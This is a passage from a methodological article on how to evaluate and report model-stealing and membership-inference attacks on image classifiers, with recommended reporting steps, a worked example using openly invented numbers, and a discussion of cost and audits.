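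Public targets suit model stealing better than membership inference, because model stealing needs neither membership labels nor shadow models. But the attacker needs images to send to the target. If the target trained on all the training data, the only fresh images from the same source are in the test set, which Oliynyk and colleagues want evaluators to keep intact. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to choose between the target's own training images and images from elsewhere. When they switched from training images to ImageNet photographs, the stolen copies' accuracy fell by an average of 19.0% on CIFAR-10 and 41.7% on CIFAR-100.

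Testing an attack on many public models shows how well it works against models that people download and use. It can't show that training caused the differences in the results, because the models also vary in size, design and age. To measure the effect of training, evaluators have to train the targets themselves.

A reasonable compromise for membership inference is to train the target on a known half of the data, using the published training recipe of a strong public model. The evaluator then knows which examples are members, can train shadow models, and can compare the target's accuracy with the public model's to see how much lower it is with the smaller training set.

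### A procedure for reporting results

Some of these steps are published recommendations, and others are inferences from the experiments.

1. Report the target's accuracy and average loss on both training and test data, along with the best known accuracy for its architecture. Readers can then tell an inaccurate target from an overconfident one. Oliynyk and colleagues ask for the target's accuracy, and Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues ask for the loss ratio and the loss curves during training. The comparison with the architecture's best result follows from Zhang and colleagues' definition of adequate training.

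2. State which weights the target, the substitute and any helper model started from. This is a recommendation by Oliynyk and colleagues, and it matters because shared pretraining can raise fidelity without any help from the queries.

3. Attack several saved copies of the target from one training run. A useful selection would be an early copy, the copy with the lowest loss on held-back data, the copy with the highest accuracy on held-back data, and the final one. This step is an inference from experiments in which leakage kept rising after test accuracy had levelled off, a trend that an attack on one copy can't reveal.

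4. Keep the architecture, the training data and the attacker's resources fixed when comparing levels of training. This too is an inference, mainly from the difficulty of interpreting SecurityNet's correlations between target accuracy and copy quality.

5. Repeat the experiment with different random seeds and report the spread. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues recommend this for membership inference. Extending it to stealing is an inference, but a safe one, since chance in training limits how closely two copies of the same target agree.

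6. For model stealing, report both accuracy and fidelity on the full standard test set, and count every query, including any that the attacker used to label a validation set. All of this comes from Oliynyk and colleagues. Keeping the test set whole matters most when two attacks differ by only a point or two.

7. For model stealing, also include a no-query baseline, which is the same substitute trained on the attacker's images without the target's answers. Shafran and colleagues made this comparison for accuracy. Reporting the baseline's agreement with the target as well is an inference from the fact that two accurate models agree on most images anyway.

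8. For membership inference, report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, the false-positive rate that the attack actually achieved, and the PPV for several shares of members. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from shadow models and assuming that at most 10% of candidates are members. When averaging over many targets, evaluators should also give the PPV calculated from the pooled rates. That addition is an inference from the results of Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, where the two versions could differ by a factor of two. If members and non-members come from different sources, a blind baseline is necessary too.

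Evaluators who want to identify the most exposed examples should rank them by score instead of listing those a threshold flags. In the 12 CIFAR-10 runs by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 368 images ranked in the top 2.24% by score every time, almost the same number as the strictest threshold flagged every time. But across all 12 runs, the top 2.24% included only 2,280 different images, fewer than half as many as the threshold flagged.

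The no-query baseline depends on which labels the attacker could get elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues used the true labels and found that their substitutes learned just as quickly from these as from the target's answers. They estimated that commercial services would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. Compared with paying $2,400 for labels, an attack that needs 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012, and one that needs 3,000 queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.80.

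Medical images are different because labelling them takes expertise. An attacker who only matched the true-label baseline could still have saved a lot of money. Evaluators should therefore say how hard it would be to get the labels without the target.

Raw query counts also need context. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), an earlier survey of model stealing, proposed dividing the query count by the number of weights in the target. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues instead divide it by the number of training examples, because they think task difficulty matters more than network size. Their largest attacks used 45,000 queries, or 0.9 per CIFAR-10 training image. Per weight, that is about 0.009 for SimpleNet and 0.002 for ResNet-34. Dividing by weights makes the attack on ResNet-34 look four times as efficient just because ResNet-34 is larger.

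### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports that "the substitute reaches 75% accuracy". With the invented numbers below, this is true of attacks on three very different targets. All three are ResNet-18s trained on the same images, and the best known accuracy for the architecture is 95%. The first target was trained for a few epochs, the second with a well-tuned recipe, and the third for much longer, without random alterations to the images. The figures are averages over five seeds.

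| | Under-trained | Well trained | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training accuracy | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Target's test accuracy | 78% | 94% | 88% |
| Target's training loss | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Target's test loss | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Substitute's accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Substitute's fidelity | 88% | 77% | 76% |
| No-query baseline's accuracy | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| No-query baseline's fidelity | 68% | 75% | 72% |
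| Members found at 0.1% FPR | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| PPV if 1% of candidates are members | 1% | 23% | 55% |

An attacker who can get true labels gains one percentage point of accuracy from querying any of these targets. The gains in fidelity, meaning the substitute's agreement with the target, differ much more. Querying the under-trained target raises agreement from 68% to 88%, so the substitute copies that model, including many of its mistakes. Querying the well-trained target raises agreement by only two points, so the substitute is little more than another classifier for the same task, and it is 19 points less accurate than the target.

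Membership inference, by contrast, does no better than guessing on the under-trained target and works best on the overfitted one. A team that tested only the under-trained target would therefore report that the model is easy to copy and leaks nothing about its training data, while a team that tested only the overfitted target would report the opposite.

If the paper has room for only one sentence, it could report that the target had 94% test accuracy and the substitute reached 75% accuracy and 77% fidelity, compared with 74% and 75% for the same network trained without the target's answers.

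### Cost, comparability and exceptions

Several of these steps require little extra computation, so they are practical even for researchers with small budgets. Measuring the target's accuracy and loss takes one pass over the data. Attacking several saved copies of the target requires no extra training if the evaluator also saves the shadow models at the same epochs. In experiments by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, running and evaluating LiRA added 15% to 17% to the time for training the shadow models. If every saved copy takes that long to attack, testing four copies instead of one raises the total time from about 34 hours to about 48. Evaluators can also use each shadow model in turn as the target, as in those experiments, to show how much results vary between training runs.

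Stealing experiments need a new substitute for each saved copy of the target and each seed. This is manageable for small networks: at seven minutes each, nine ResNet-18 substitutes (three copies, three seeds) would take about an hour. It is much harder for large models, and a team that can use only one target and one seed should present its result as a single case. The team can still report the target's accuracy, loss and starting weights.

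Better targets can also make new results harder to compare with old ones. Oliynyk and colleagues accept that researchers may need simpler models to make that comparison. The obvious solution is to test both a target that matches the older paper and a well-trained one, and to draw conclusions about present-day risk only from the well-trained one.

However, existing results on model stealing are already less comparable than one might expect. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two stealing attacks can be compared fairly only if both attackers have the same kind of data, receive the same kind of answers from the target and know the same amount about its architecture. They distinguish 24 combinations of these conditions. The most studied combination accounts for at most 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have no papers.

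Some deployed models are poorly trained or overfitted, and a weak target may represent them well. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues argue that the models most vulnerable to membership inference are the least suitable for sensitive uses, because those uses demand accuracy and strong regularisation. Their argument concerns which models owners should deploy and doesn't establish which ones they do deploy. They also acknowledge that leakage can return when data are scarce or some classes have few examples. To represent a clinic with 500 scans, an evaluator should train a model as well as possible on 500 scans. Evaluators should report which owners their target is meant to represent.

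Researchers who test an attack on a commercial service don't have to guess how companies train their models. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend such tests as a supplement, but note that an outsider often can't measure accuracy on the service's original task, that the provider may change the model at any time, and that copying it may violate the owner's rights. A successful attack on a service is good evidence of a practical threat, but it provides little evidence about the effect of training because the attacker doesn't know how the provider trained the model.

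Audits that look for the worst case need different rules. A company auditing a model before release already has its target, and should attack that exact model with the strongest attacker it can simulate. It can tune the attack's threshold using the model's actual training data, which an outsider couldn't realistically do, to get a more cautious estimate of the risk. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues regard LiRA as a useful upper bound in such audits. But LiRA can understate the risk from an attacker who has the model's weights, since an attack that used them clearly outperformed it in one of Bai and colleagues' tests.

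A badly overfitted target would be a poor choice for studying worst-case model stealing, even if it were the worst case for membership inference. In *ML-Doctor*, the targets that leaked the most about which examples they were trained on were generally the hardest to steal, so a target chosen to exaggerate one risk would probably understate the other.
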